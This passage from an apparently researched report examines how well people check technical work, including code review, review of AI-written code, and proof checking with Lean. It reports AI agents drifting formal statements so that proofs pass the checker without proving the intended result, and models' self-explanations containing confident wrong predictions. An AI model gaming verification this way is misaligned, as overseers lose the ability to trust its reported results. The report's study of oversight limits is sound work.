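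AI stand-ins can also get the right answer without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict how a smaller model would classify texts, such as which occupation it would assign to a biography. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% when given only the task and the category names, with no information about the smaller model. They were presumably classifying the texts themselves. Adding explanations changed their predictions very little.

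One fix is to hide the category names, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class 0". With the names hidden, Poché and colleagues tested a dummy explanation that only revealed them. It scored higher than every real explanation method they tested, though it contained nothing about how the smaller model worked.

The choice of AI stand-in for human readers can reverse a result. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested models' explanations of their own behaviour on five AI readers of different strengths. Explanations from the original models gave no benefit. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped the weak readers but made the strong ones worse, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. The paper suggests that its results may differ from a positive result by Mayne and colleagues (2026) because the two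 studies used different tasks. It is unclear whether human overseers would behave more like the weak readers or the strong ones.

Zhu and colleagues were more careful than most and chose settings in which their AI raters agreed moderately well with the students. They found that more accurate models tended to produce wrong answers that were harder for these raters to catch. If the same is true for people, checking will get harder as models improve. But they compared the raters with people on 40 mathematics problems, and on none of the factual questions that the finding also covers.

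## How many defects do code reviewers find?

Most software teams have a second programmer read a code change before it goes into the product. These reviewers check technical work they did not write, usually with limited time, so they resemble overseers more than the students and online volunteers in most experiments on model explanations do. In an experiment designed to resemble ordinary review, participants found only about half of the simple bugs planted in fewer than 300 lines of code.

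### Experiments with known defects

In that experiment, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (*First Come First Served*, 2022) asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change as they normally would. The change covered five files of 44 to 63 lines each. Two of the files contained a seeded error, which the researchers did not mention.

One bug was in a discount rule. Customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off, according to the comment above the code, but the code tests for levels greater than 2, so customers at level 2 get no discount. The other was a missing "break" command in a list of shipping rates. Without it, the program calculates the UK rate and then continues to the next rule, which doubles it. A reviewer could spot either bug without opening another file.

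| Share of reviewers who found the bug | Its file came first | Its file came last | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount error | 61% | 36% | 49% |
| Missing "break" | 52% | 43% | 47% |

Twenty-six people found both bugs, 50 found one and 30 found neither. Lack of effort doesn't explain much of these differences, because the researchers had excluded anyone who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes on the review. Neither years of professional programming nor experience with code review predicted who would find the bugs, though the sample could be too small to show a modest effect.

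An older experiment compared reading code with testing it. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, recruited 32 professional programmers from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation and 42 students. The four small programs in the study contained 34 known faults, many of them made by the original programmers. Each participant checked three programs, using a different method for each. When reading, they worked out what each piece of code did, combined the pieces into a description of the whole program and compared that with the specification. When testing, they ran the program and looked for wrong results.

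The share of faults the professionals found was 16 percentage points higher with reading than with the two testing methods, even though they had more experience of testing. This result may not be typical, because the students did no better by reading than by testing against the specification, and this way of reading did worse than testing in pooled results from later experiments.

Testers also noticed only 70% of the faults that their own tests had exposed in the program's output. The apartment buyers similarly did not always recognise the pricing model's flaw, even though they could see it on the screen.

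Results varied widely from person to person in this experiment too. The most senior professionals found more faults than the others, but the correlation between years of experience and faults found was only 0.22. The professionals who read the code also estimated what share of the faults they had found, and their estimates correlated at 0.79 with the true share. For people testing against the specification, there was no correlation. It may therefore be worth asking an overseer who has read something closely how much they think they missed. However, the high correlation only shows that better readers tended to give higher estimates, and the estimates themselves may still have been inaccurate.

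Experiments on real projects are more lifelike, but the true number of defects is unknown. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) studied 88 inspections of a compiler that developers at Lucent Technologies were writing for telephone-switch software. They considered estimating the total number of defects from the overlap between reviewers' lists, as ecologists estimate a fish population from how many marked fish they catch again. They gave up on the method partly because reviewers often found completely different defects. This suggests that reviewers were not each finding most of the defects, although short lists can fail to overlap by chance.

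In the Lucent inspections, 18% of the issues that teams recorded at their meetings were true defects, 60% concerned readability or coding style, and 22% were roughly equivalent to false alarms because they led to no change. Only 13% of the issues on the lists that reviewers brought to the meetings were true defects.

Porter and colleagues also randomly varied the number of reviewers (one, two or four) and the number of sessions. Neither significantly affected how many defects the inspections found, but the researchers stopped using a lone reviewer in a single session because those inspections were ineffective.

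### Size, pace and file order

The best-known advice on code review is to read 200 to 400 lines at a time, at less than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. It comes from a study of reviews at Cisco, published by SmartBear, which sells a code-review tool. That commercial interest is a reason for caution, but a bigger problem is that the study measured defects found per line, which can't show what share of the defects reviewers missed. A reviewer who finds six defects in 300 lines gets the same score whether the code contained six or thirty. Porter and colleagues used the same kind of measure at Lucent for lack of a better one, but called it inaccurate because it assumes that all code has the same density of defects.

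Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk published a better test of the pace rule in 2009. They used records from a training programme in which developers reviewed their own small programs and then logged the defects found in later steps such as testing. At 200 lines an hour or less, developers caught more than half of the defects in their code. Pace still mattered after the researchers adjusted for differences in ability. However, the developers chose their own pace and were checking code they had just written. The true detection rate was probably lower, because the records leave out defects that testing also missed.

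There is decent evidence for reading slowly, but even a small, slow review is unlikely to catch everything. The change in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment was within the recommended size, and reviewers still missed half of the bugs.

Where a bug appears in the change also matters. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and most people start at the top. In the experiment, the share of people who found the discount error fell from 61% to 36% when its file came last. People also found the missing "break" less often when its file came last, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The first file was on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. About three quarters of participants said the bug's position had made no difference to them.

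Fregnan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 219,476 changes to popular open-source projects, where files listed later received fewer comments. It is less clear how many extra bugs get through as a result. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) traced what happened to files after review in 330,343 changes. About 57% of the files listed first were later part of a bug fix, compared with 62% of those listed thirtieth.

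The gap is small, and file order may not be the cause. Only a change with at least 30 files has a thirtieth file, so the comparison partly reflects the size of the change. The measure is also crude, because more than half of all the files later appeared in a bug fix, and many of those fixes may have been unrelated to the lines under review.

Rahman and colleagues have clearer evidence that reviewers pay less attention to each file when a change is long. Each additional file in a change reduced the odds that any given file would get a comment by 8.7%. If that effect is constant, ten more files would reduce the odds by about 60%. However, files were less likely to need a later fix when they were part of a change of around ten files than when they were part of a smaller or larger one, possibly because reviewers of very small changes see too little of the surrounding code.

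Fregnan and colleagues suggest putting the riskiest file first, which is an easy improvement. But someone has to know which file is riskiest, and the new order probably takes attention away from the files moved to the end.

### Which defects reviewers find

Most defects that reviewers find make code harder to understand or change without affecting what the software visibly does. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classified 759 defects from nine industrial reviews and 23 student reviews, and three quarters were of this kind. The share at Lucent was almost the same, where 77% of the issues concerned maintenance, excluding false alarms.

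These issues matter to anyone who works on the code later. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment comparing two versions of a system that did the same things, in which programmers took 36% longer to fix errors in the version with the poorer structure. But comments about naming and layout do little to help an overseer judge whether a change is safe.

These studies show the mix of defects that reviewers reported, not the share of each kind that they missed, so they don't establish that reviewers are bad at finding functional bugs in particular. Most code may contain more untidiness than bugs. Mäntylä and Lassenius also defined defects generously, counting anything that the review team agreed was a departure from good quality.

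There is better evidence that defects are harder to find when they involve several parts of the code. In a 2019 experiment, Tobias Baum and colleagues tested this by measuring developers' working memory and their performance in code review. According to Fregnan and colleagues' summary, people with greater working memory capacity were better at finding defects spread across different places in the code, but working memory made little difference for other kinds of defect. The limit on interacting parts would predict this result. A reviewer can check the discount rule against the comment directly above it, but to find a bug that depends on two distant functions, they have to remember one while reading the other.

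The result is a correlation, so people with greater working memory may have differed in other ways too. Reviewers can sometimes find interface faults, which arise where parts of a program connect. In Basili and Selby's experiment, reading caught more of these faults than testing did. But the programs were small, and the method made readers work out how the pieces fitted together. Finding such faults is much harder for someone skimming a change that touches 20 files.

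Reviewers are unlikely to notice a security flaw if they have never heard of the attack it permits. In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the apparent difference in skill may have been a difference in how readily they reported problems.

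A later experiment asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review code that failed to check its input properly. They were much more likely to notice the flaw when the code also made a familiar kind of attack visible. The researchers then prompted people about the flaw and had them review the code again. This helped, but many still could not find it unless the familiar attack was visible. Some of the original misses were apparently lapses of attention, which a prompt can fix, but others look like gaps in knowledge, which require training.

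This fits developers' own accounts of what makes security review difficult. They mainly mention a lack of training and knowledge, but also the difficulty of seeing how separate parts of the code interact. Adding reviewers may help, since early evidence from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, suggested that reviews with more than two reviewers were more successful at finding security problems. This differs from the Lucent result, perhaps because security knowledge is unevenly spread and a larger group is more likely to include someone who has it.

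### Reviewing code written by AI

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its developers to use AI to double the number of changes they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 changes at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target after ten months. By then AI had written about 90% of changes, and the typical change had grown from 35 lines to 61.

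The number of changes had more than tripled, but the number of human reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to deal with. The company coped mainly by using automated reviewers, as the table shows.

| Share of all changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
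| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

Approvals without comment stayed at about half of all changes, but there were far more changes. The typical reviewer approved roughly twice as many changes without comment as before, while still commenting on only about three a month. Among changes that a person reviewed, the share with no comment rose from about 56% to 69%.

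The Lucent inspections give a rough idea of what it would take to check all this code thoroughly. They took about 22 person-hours per thousand lines. At that rate, inspecting one developer's monthly output would have taken about 16 hours before the target and 59 hours in April 2026. (This treats every change as if it were of median size, so the real figures would probably be higher.)

Reviewers in open-source AI projects are also writing fewer comments per line of code. Bodkin and colleagues examined projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026, comments per line had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 level on AI-assisted changes and to 46% on changes with no sign of AI use. The drop in the second group suggests that most of the decline isn't specific to AI-assisted code. However, the researchers could detect AI use only when it left a trace, so some of the apparently human changes probably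 involved AI.

Both sets of figures are consistent with reviewers writing about as many comments as before, spread over more code. The median regular contributor in Bodkin and colleagues' data submitted 183% more code than in early 2024, or 2.8 times as much. If the number of comments had stayed the same, comments per line would have fallen to 35% of their earlier level. This matches the observed fall only approximately, because the two calculations cover different sets of changes, but the pattern resembles the one at the company, where reviewers commented on three reviews a month.

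*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written and human-written changes in the same projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In those projects, 29% of AI-written changes received no review, against 35% of human-written ones. Across all 33,596 AI-written changes in the study, the figure was 61%, which is misleading without that comparison. People took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written changes and 31% of the human-written ones, but they did different things. About a quarter of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with 2% on human-written changes.

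The trend is also disputed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of the AI-written changes accepted on GitHub in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 this share had fallen towards the rate for human-written changes, which is steady at about 14%, whereas the trend at the company was the opposite. For 40% of AI-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the AI to write it. AI-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

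Fewer comments could mean the code is better. Most review comments used to concern style and maintainability, so a tidy AI-written change may give reviewers less to comment on, and an automated reviewer may fix small problems before a person looks. The company's quality figures are consistent with this. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature, though He and colleagues call this evidence coarse.

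Other results from the same company are evidence against the idea that AI-written code needs less checking. After adjusting for size, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance. If reviewers had found them easier to approve, we would expect fewer comments and faster acceptance. The large drop in comments on apparently human-written code also suggests that reviewers were short of time.

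Stable reversal rates do not show that review is still working, because a team reverses a change only after someone notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best response. A subtle bug or a security hole can go unnoticed for years. He et al. acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems, and they claim only that quality did not drop suddenly.

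Comments are an imperfect measure too. A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, and Rahman and colleagues found that files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. People probably give each line less attention now than they did in 2024, and so catch a smaller share of the defects. Whether more defects reach users depends on how many the automated reviewers catch and how many the AI introduces. The company could have found out what its human reviewers were missing by planting bugs in some of the changes, but the study relied on records of ordinary work.

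## How reliably do people check mathematical proofs?

Proofs ought to be easier to check than code, because each step should follow from the ones before it and a reader needs only the page and some background knowledge. The evidence suggests that experts judge short proofs well and check long ones selectively. It comes from watching mathematicians read, from interviews with journal editors, and from the AI-written proofs that people have had to check in 2026. Nobody seems to have repeated the code-review experiments with research mathematics, planting errors in long proofs and counting how many the experts find. Software can now check every step, but someone still has to decide whether the theorem has the intended meaning.

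### How mathematicians read a proof

*How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) reports on eight research mathematicians who thought aloud while judging arguments in number theory. Four were short attempts to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. The other four were at the level of an advanced undergraduate course, and Weber had made one of them wrong on purpose.

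In an earlier study, eight undergraduates judging the same short arguments did no better than chance at first. The mathematicians did much better. On six of the eight arguments, all who reached a verdict agreed. Most of the mathematicians finished all four short arguments in under ten minutes, but five of the eight got through only two of the advanced arguments in 45 minutes. Four of the mathematicians could not settle whether one step in a published proof was justified.

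Weber counted 225 occasions on which someone read a claim that they could reasonably judge. The table shows what they did.

| Response to a claim in the proof | Occasions |
|---|---|
| Accepted it at once, without comment | 122 |
| Accepted it after thinking of an informal reason | 33 |
| Accepted it after trying examples | 19 |
| Accepted it after working out a short proof | 15 |
| Accepted it for some other reason | 10 |
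| Rejected it | 20 |
| Could not decide | 6 |

So the mathematicians accepted 199 claims and worked out a proof for only 15 of them. Many of the rest were probably too obvious to need one. But on 12 occasions they relied on examples without finding a general reason. One argument, for instance, claimed that 3 raised to an even power, plus 1, always leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8. One mathematician worked out that 3² + 1 = 10, which fits, and moved on. The claim is true, but the same example also fits a false one, that the remainder is always 10 when the number is divided by 16. (3⁴ + 1 is 82, which leaves 2.)

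These shortcuts did little harm in this study, perhaps because the mathematicians chose their examples with some understanding of the subject. One mathematician said that examples are less useful in topology. Only one of the advanced arguments contained a planted flaw, so the study can't establish a detection rate for harder material.

The eight mathematicians disagreed most about a five-line argument that goes straight from "n × n is a multiple of 3" to "n is a multiple of 3". The step is correct because a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, but the argument omits this reason. Five eventually rejected it, all with reservations. They understood the mathematics but were unsure what a student at that stage could take for granted.

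In a larger study in 2013, Matthew Inglis and colleagues showed 109 research mathematicians a short calculus proof, and the mathematicians also disagreed substantially about whether it was valid. Most of those who accepted the proof still accepted it after reading an objection from other mathematicians. An overseer who hears that an expert has approved a proof therefore needs to know what the expert was willing to leave unproved.

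### What referees check

Journals ask referees to check proofs that are much longer and newer than these. In *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024), a sociologist's study, 87 journal editors described how referees do this. A paper often has only one referee, and referees rarely read line by line. They look for anything suspicious and for places where that kind of proof is likely to fail, then check those parts in detail. They usually know who wrote the paper and consider the author's record, though a good reputation in one area doesn't count for much in another.

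Smaller surveys had similar results. In one that Greiffenhagen cites, only half of the 13 editors expected referees to check every detail. In another, of 54 mathematicians, some said they checked everything and others said they trusted certain authors. Referees seldom find a plain mistake. More often they find a gap they can't follow, which the author usually manages to fill. The editors thought that refereeing "adds a bit of certainty" but doesn't guarantee that a paper is correct.

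The number of errors that get through is hard to estimate. In 1935 a Belgian mathematician, Maurice Lecat, listed 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians, and an editor once joked that half of all published papers are flawed, but neither figure shows what share of errors checkers catch. Editors believe that mathematicians eventually find the mistakes in important papers when they try to use the results, but this can take years.

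Selective checking probably makes sense when a careful person wrote the proof, since the errors are likely to be in the difficult steps. It makes less sense for a proof by an AI system, which has no comparable track record and may make a mistake in a step that looks routine.

Referees do check everything when a result is important enough. Two of the referees for Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem spent the summer of 1993 checking it and emailed him questions every day. The review exposed a serious gap, which he repaired about a year later with Richard Taylor's help.

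A panel of twelve referees spent about four years checking the proof of the Kepler conjecture that Thomas Hales submitted in 1998. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. The proof combined a long written argument with a large amount of computer calculation. The referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all of the calculations. The 99% expressed their confidence, and nobody knows how often panels that confident are right.

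### Proofs that nobody can survey

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, using a computer to work through more cases than a person could check. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read and understand it. He argued that if nobody can, people believe the theorem because they trust a machine, which is closer to trusting an experiment than to following a proof.

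Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a related argument about computer programs in the same year. According to *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026), the three argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because many people have read, doubted, simplified, taught and used it. A long mechanical verification is unreadable, so it never goes through this process or earns the same trust.

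The history of the four-colour theorem fits neither argument well. Alfred Kempe published a short, readable proof in 1879, and nobody found the mistake in it for eleven years. The later computer-assisted proof, which was too long for anyone to check in full by hand, turned out to be correct.

Proof checkers are the main reply to these objections. A mathematician, or now more often an AI system, writes the proof in a formal language in which every step is explicit. A small core program, called the kernel, then checks it. The kernel is short enough for people to study, and a second kernel written by someone else can repeat the check. Mathematicians have used this approach on both of the disputed proofs. Hales's team finished a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture in 2014, and it runs to more than 500,000 lines, according to *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*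 (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

A proof checker removes most of the difficulty that comes from length. It checks the last line as thoroughly as the first and can compare steps that are thousands of pages apart. Someone who relies on its result has to confirm that the proof leaves no step marked as unfinished ("sorry" in Lean) and adds no unusual assumptions, both of which software can list automatically. The part that a person must still read and judge, the audit surface, is chiefly the statement of the theorem and the definitions it depends on.

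### When a correct proof proves the wrong thing

Suppose someone announces a proof that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13). The formal statement is that for every number N, there are primes p and q, both larger than N, such that q − p is at most 2.

A proof checker will accept a very short proof of this. The proof uses any prime larger than N as both p and q, so their difference is 0, which is at most 2. The theorem is true, but it establishes only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid had already proved.

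A careful reader would notice this and require p and q to be different. That may still not be enough in Lean, where subtraction for counting numbers stops at zero, so 5 − 11 equals 0. The proof can therefore satisfy the condition by choosing p to be the larger prime, however far apart the two are. Writing the condition as q = p + 2 fixes the problem. Anyone could catch the first mistake by reading slowly, but catching the second requires knowing Lean's convention. The statement is one line long and relates only three numbers, so the difficulty comes entirely from the new concept.

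Kallel and El Louadi describe a similar slip in a serious project connected with the proof of the Kepler conjecture. The theorem bounds the density of any packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 plus c/r, where c is a constant. A single c was supposed to work for every packing, but as stated, c could depend on the packing. The two versions differ only in the order of the phrases "for every packing" and "there is a constant". For any one packing, the extra term still shrinks to zero as the ball grows, so the conjecture in its usual form still follows. However, the weaker version doesn't give a single ball size beyond which the bound is close to π/√18 for all packings.

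AI systems can make such slips more common, because a changed statement may be easier to prove. Lu and colleagues call this statement drift. They supervised AI agents that formalised a theorem from quantum complexity theory in 63 days, producing 126,367 lines of Lean. The original paper showed that two expressions, computed in different ways, are equal. An early draft by the agents defined one expression as the other, so the equality was true by definition and the paper's result was left unproved. In another draft, the agents assumed that the object a lemma was meant to construct already existed.

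All of these drafts passed the proof checker. At the end of April, 114 of the project's 283 target statements were still incomplete, although it seemed to be only one unfinished proof away from success. When the team restored the intended meanings, the number of unfinished proofs rose to ten.

### The paper and the checked proof

People rarely read a formal proof. They read the ordinary paper that comes with it, which can be wrong even if the formal proof passes. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show why in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*.

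Researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a different, valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean accepted the proof might conclude that the original argument was sound.

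The same thing happened on a larger scale with OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth force drives the fluid. One bound in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest result in the Lean code uses five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere the paper and the code reach different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code supports the final theorem but doesn't check the paper's own reasoning, though they don't claim that the paper is wrong.

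This is another case of the faithfulness problem from the start of the report. The paper is an explanation of why the theorem is true, and a reader can find it convincing even though the verified proof works differently. The difference matters little to someone who only needs the theorem, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper or who takes the paper as evidence of how the AI solved the problem.

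Sometimes the paper also claims more than anyone has formalised. In December 2026, OpenAI released six manuscripts about four-dimensional spaces that have the overall shape of a sphere but a different smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The manuscripts also claim that infinitely many exist.

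### A small audit surface that needs an expert

In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and computer science, all with Lean proofs. The release was careful by the standards of the field. The proofs had no unfinished steps and used only three standard assumptions. The release also supported checking with a second kernel and put the theorem statements in separate files so people could read them without the proofs.

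Kallel and El Louadi measured the statements left to read at 55.6 kilobytes and the proofs at 20.6 megabytes, 379 times as much. If lines are about as long throughout as in the one file whose length they give, the statements come to roughly 1,700 lines. At 200 lines an hour, a careful pace for code review, a person could read them all in about a day.

The statements contain 218 definitions written for this release, though every file also imports Lean's shared library, which many mathematicians have examined. The problem about lattices, which is relevant to cryptography, needed 40 definitions, including a new definition of NP-hardness, while others needed only three. To understand a statement, a reader has to compare each of these definitions with its standard meaning, and a mistake in any of them could change what the theorem says.

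Checking that a Lean definition matches the original can take specialist knowledge. For example, property (T) of a group concerns all the ways the group can act on certain spaces, but the Lean version considers only spaces up to a certain size. This restriction is probably harmless, because for the groups in question a larger space can always be cut down to a small enough one, but a layperson would not know that and so could not tell whether the restriction matters.

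OpenAI's records list the release as "agent-reviewed", meaning AI systems reviewed it. Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that this doesn't prove that no person read the statements. They contrast the release with OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture three months earlier, for which mathematicians published a readable, verified version on the day of the announcement. The contrast is less clear-cut than they suggest. They count five mathematicians, but *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, lists nine authors, who almost certainly started reading before the announcement. A company can't easily arrange that much advance reading for ten results at once.

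Their most practical recommendation is to use the shared library's definitions wherever they exist. In another case from 2026, an AI system turned a counterexample in algebra into a 1,076-line Lean file. Because the file's main statement used only concepts from the library, the mathematician who received it needed less than five minutes to confirm that the file compiled and that the statement was the right one.

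### Can a machine judge what a statement means?

Kallel and El Louadi also argue that no machine can ever take over this judgement. They credit the argument to the philosopher James Fetzer, who made a similar one about computer programs in 1988. A program would need a formal version of an informal question to test whether a formal statement matches it. Somebody would then have to check that version against the informal question, which is the same problem again. The process stops only when a person decides that some formal version matches the question.

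This argument gives good reason to think that nobody can *prove* a formal statement matches an informal question, but little reason to think that only people can judge whether it does. A language model can read the question in English and the statement in Lean and give an opinion on whether they match, as a human expert does. Neither opinion is a proof, so an overseer should want to know how often the model and the expert each miss a mismatch.

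Machines already do part of this checking. When Bastounis and colleagues pointed GPT-6 Astra to the lemma they were worried about, it found the mismatch between four and five derivatives in under three and a half minutes. In Lu and colleagues' project, a simple program looked for theorems that assume their own conclusions, and AI agents compared each change with the original paper. More than half of the 21,651 review comments and reports concerned the mathematics or its agreement with the paper. But the team evidently didn't trust the automated review to be enough, because they still had one of the original paper's authors check the main theorem, and they traced the definitions beneath it down to Lean's basic terms.

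Bastounis and colleagues show mathematically that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, a task that no algorithm can always perform. But their result is about methods that never fail on any text, a standard that human readers don't meet either. We can infer little from it about how well a machine would do on ordinary papers.

A weaker version of the claim holds up. Someone has to know what the question was, and if one AI system writes the theorem and another confirms its meaning, an overseer who can't read the statement is trusting both. The value of such help depends on how often it catches errors, and neither project reports a measured rate.

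### How the Connes dispute ended

One of OpenAI's ten results became a test of how reliably people check proofs. Connes's rigidity conjecture, from around 1980, concerns infinite groups with property (T) and infinite conjugacy classes. The second condition means roughly that every element except the identity has infinitely many equivalents within the group. According to the conjecture, a certain algebra built from such a group always determines the group it came from. OpenAI's proof constructs different groups with the same algebra.

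Within a day, a critique appeared that claimed the groups don't have infinite conjugacy classes. According to its abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on a mathematics forum in September, the critique traced the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean and found two separate failures. Like the original proof, both objections compile in Lean without errors, according to the abstract, which concludes that the conjecture remains open.

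Unless Lean is inconsistent, the two sides can't both have proved what they claimed, so at least one of them had formalised something different. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, other people found an apparent error in its group theory, and the institution named on the critique seemed to exist only as a website. Some people asked language models which side was right. Four weeks later, Kallel and El Louadi still considered the matter unresolved and argued that only a specialist in the field could settle it.

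Their own description of the Lean file suggests that this objection was easier to settle than that. They say the formal statement explicitly requires infinite conjugacy classes and defines them in the standard way. If so, Lean had already confirmed that the groups in the formal proof meet the condition, and anyone able to read that one definition could have rejected the objection. Checking the other definitions, such as property (T) and the algebra itself, still required an expert, but the critique wasn't about those.

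Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, soon added evidence by disproving the conjecture with a different pair of groups, found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhou had a draft before OpenAI's announcement, presented the argument in an ordinary 20-page paper and thanked specialists for their comments. The paper also describes OpenAI's groups as having both required properties. Weisstein's reference entry, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, now lists the conjecture as disproved by OpenAI's construction.

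The conjecture is therefore false, and mathematicians treat OpenAI's disproof as correct. The dispute seems to have faded as this evidence built up, without any formal ruling on the critique. A second proof that uses a different method helps an overseer because it is unlikely to share a mistaken definition with the first, but few AI results will come with one.

### What the proofs of 2026 have shown

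In February 2026, eleven mathematicians began the First Proof project by releasing ten lemmas from their current research for AI systems to prove. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that expert reviewers judged about five of OpenAI's solutions correct, while a majority of assessors accepted six from a Google DeepMind system. The need for a majority suggests that the assessors didn't always agree.

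The project's second batch came with detailed referee reports. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, used them to assemble 16 AI-written proofs in which the experts had marked 24 errors. They also collected 100 research papers containing 109 errors that the papers' authors later corrected. Both collections show that experts can find errors in research mathematics, but not what share they find, because the collections include only errors that someone noticed.

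In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, about half of them unverified. Within days it had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Those 17 are 2.4% of the total, which is a minimum because few people can have read most of the manuscripts so quickly. A referee who reads only the key passages could miss a sign error. Liu, who helped build an AI system for checking proofs, says it found mistakes in all eleven of the OpenAI preprints it examined. A mistake can be anything from a wrong constant to a broken argument, so the theorems may still be true.

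Formalising a published proof gives a better idea of what human readers miss, because the proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. The quantum complexity theorem that Lu and colleagues worked on replaced an earlier, stronger version. Researchers had built several results on that version before anyone found a gap in its proof, and its authors published the weaker replacement to rescue the most important ones. The formalisation corrected two conditions in the replacement's statement and several mistakes in its error bounds. All of these errors were repairable, and the main result ended up slightly stronger.

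Mathematicians take much longer to check AI-generated proofs than AI agents take to produce them. About ten thousand AI agents found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours, and formalising it took another 17. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) note in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that mathematicians had still not finished reviewing the 166-page report later that month. They also expect to need months to review all the notes, drafts and proofs that their own agents produced in a few weeks. They found no major error in the part they had checked, but they can't infer much about the rest from that.

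Some proofs are now far too long for anyone to read. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Liu reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. The hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, so a specialist can fairly quickly check what Lean has proved. But reading the code from start to finish is unlikely to be the way to understand *why* the hypothesis is true.

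When mathematicians want to understand an AI proof, they often rebuild it. One of the October manuscripts proved that Landau–Siegel zeros, which are certain exceptions to the expected pattern of prime numbers, don't exist. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how mathematicians, most of them using AI, produced simpler and simpler versions over the following weeks, until an undergraduate had a three-page one. Bryce Kerr, who wrote another of the new versions, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI to explain the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and goes back with questions when he gets stuck.

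This is slower than reading a summary, but it is a much better test, because a false step is likely to show up when Kerr tries to prove it. It works only when a short proof exists. Kerr also verifies only his own proof, so the original manuscript could still contain errors that he never came across.

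## How often do expert auditors miss errors?

When medical journals planted errors in papers and sent the papers to their usual reviewers, the reviewers reported about a third of the serious errors. Research mathematics has no such experiment. Radiologists do much better, finding nearly nine in ten of the breast cancers present at screening. The people who approved the safety case for a British military aircraft did much worse, missing the hazard that later destroyed one of the aircraft.

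### Errors planted in medical papers

In 1998, William Baxt and colleagues wrote a fictitious report of a migraine drug trial, with 10 major and 13 minor errors, and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency-medicine journal. The 203 who replied found about a third of the major errors on average. Two thirds did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions. Of those who made a recommendation, 117 wanted to reject the paper, 67 wanted revisions, and 15, who had found only 17% of the major errors, would have accepted it.

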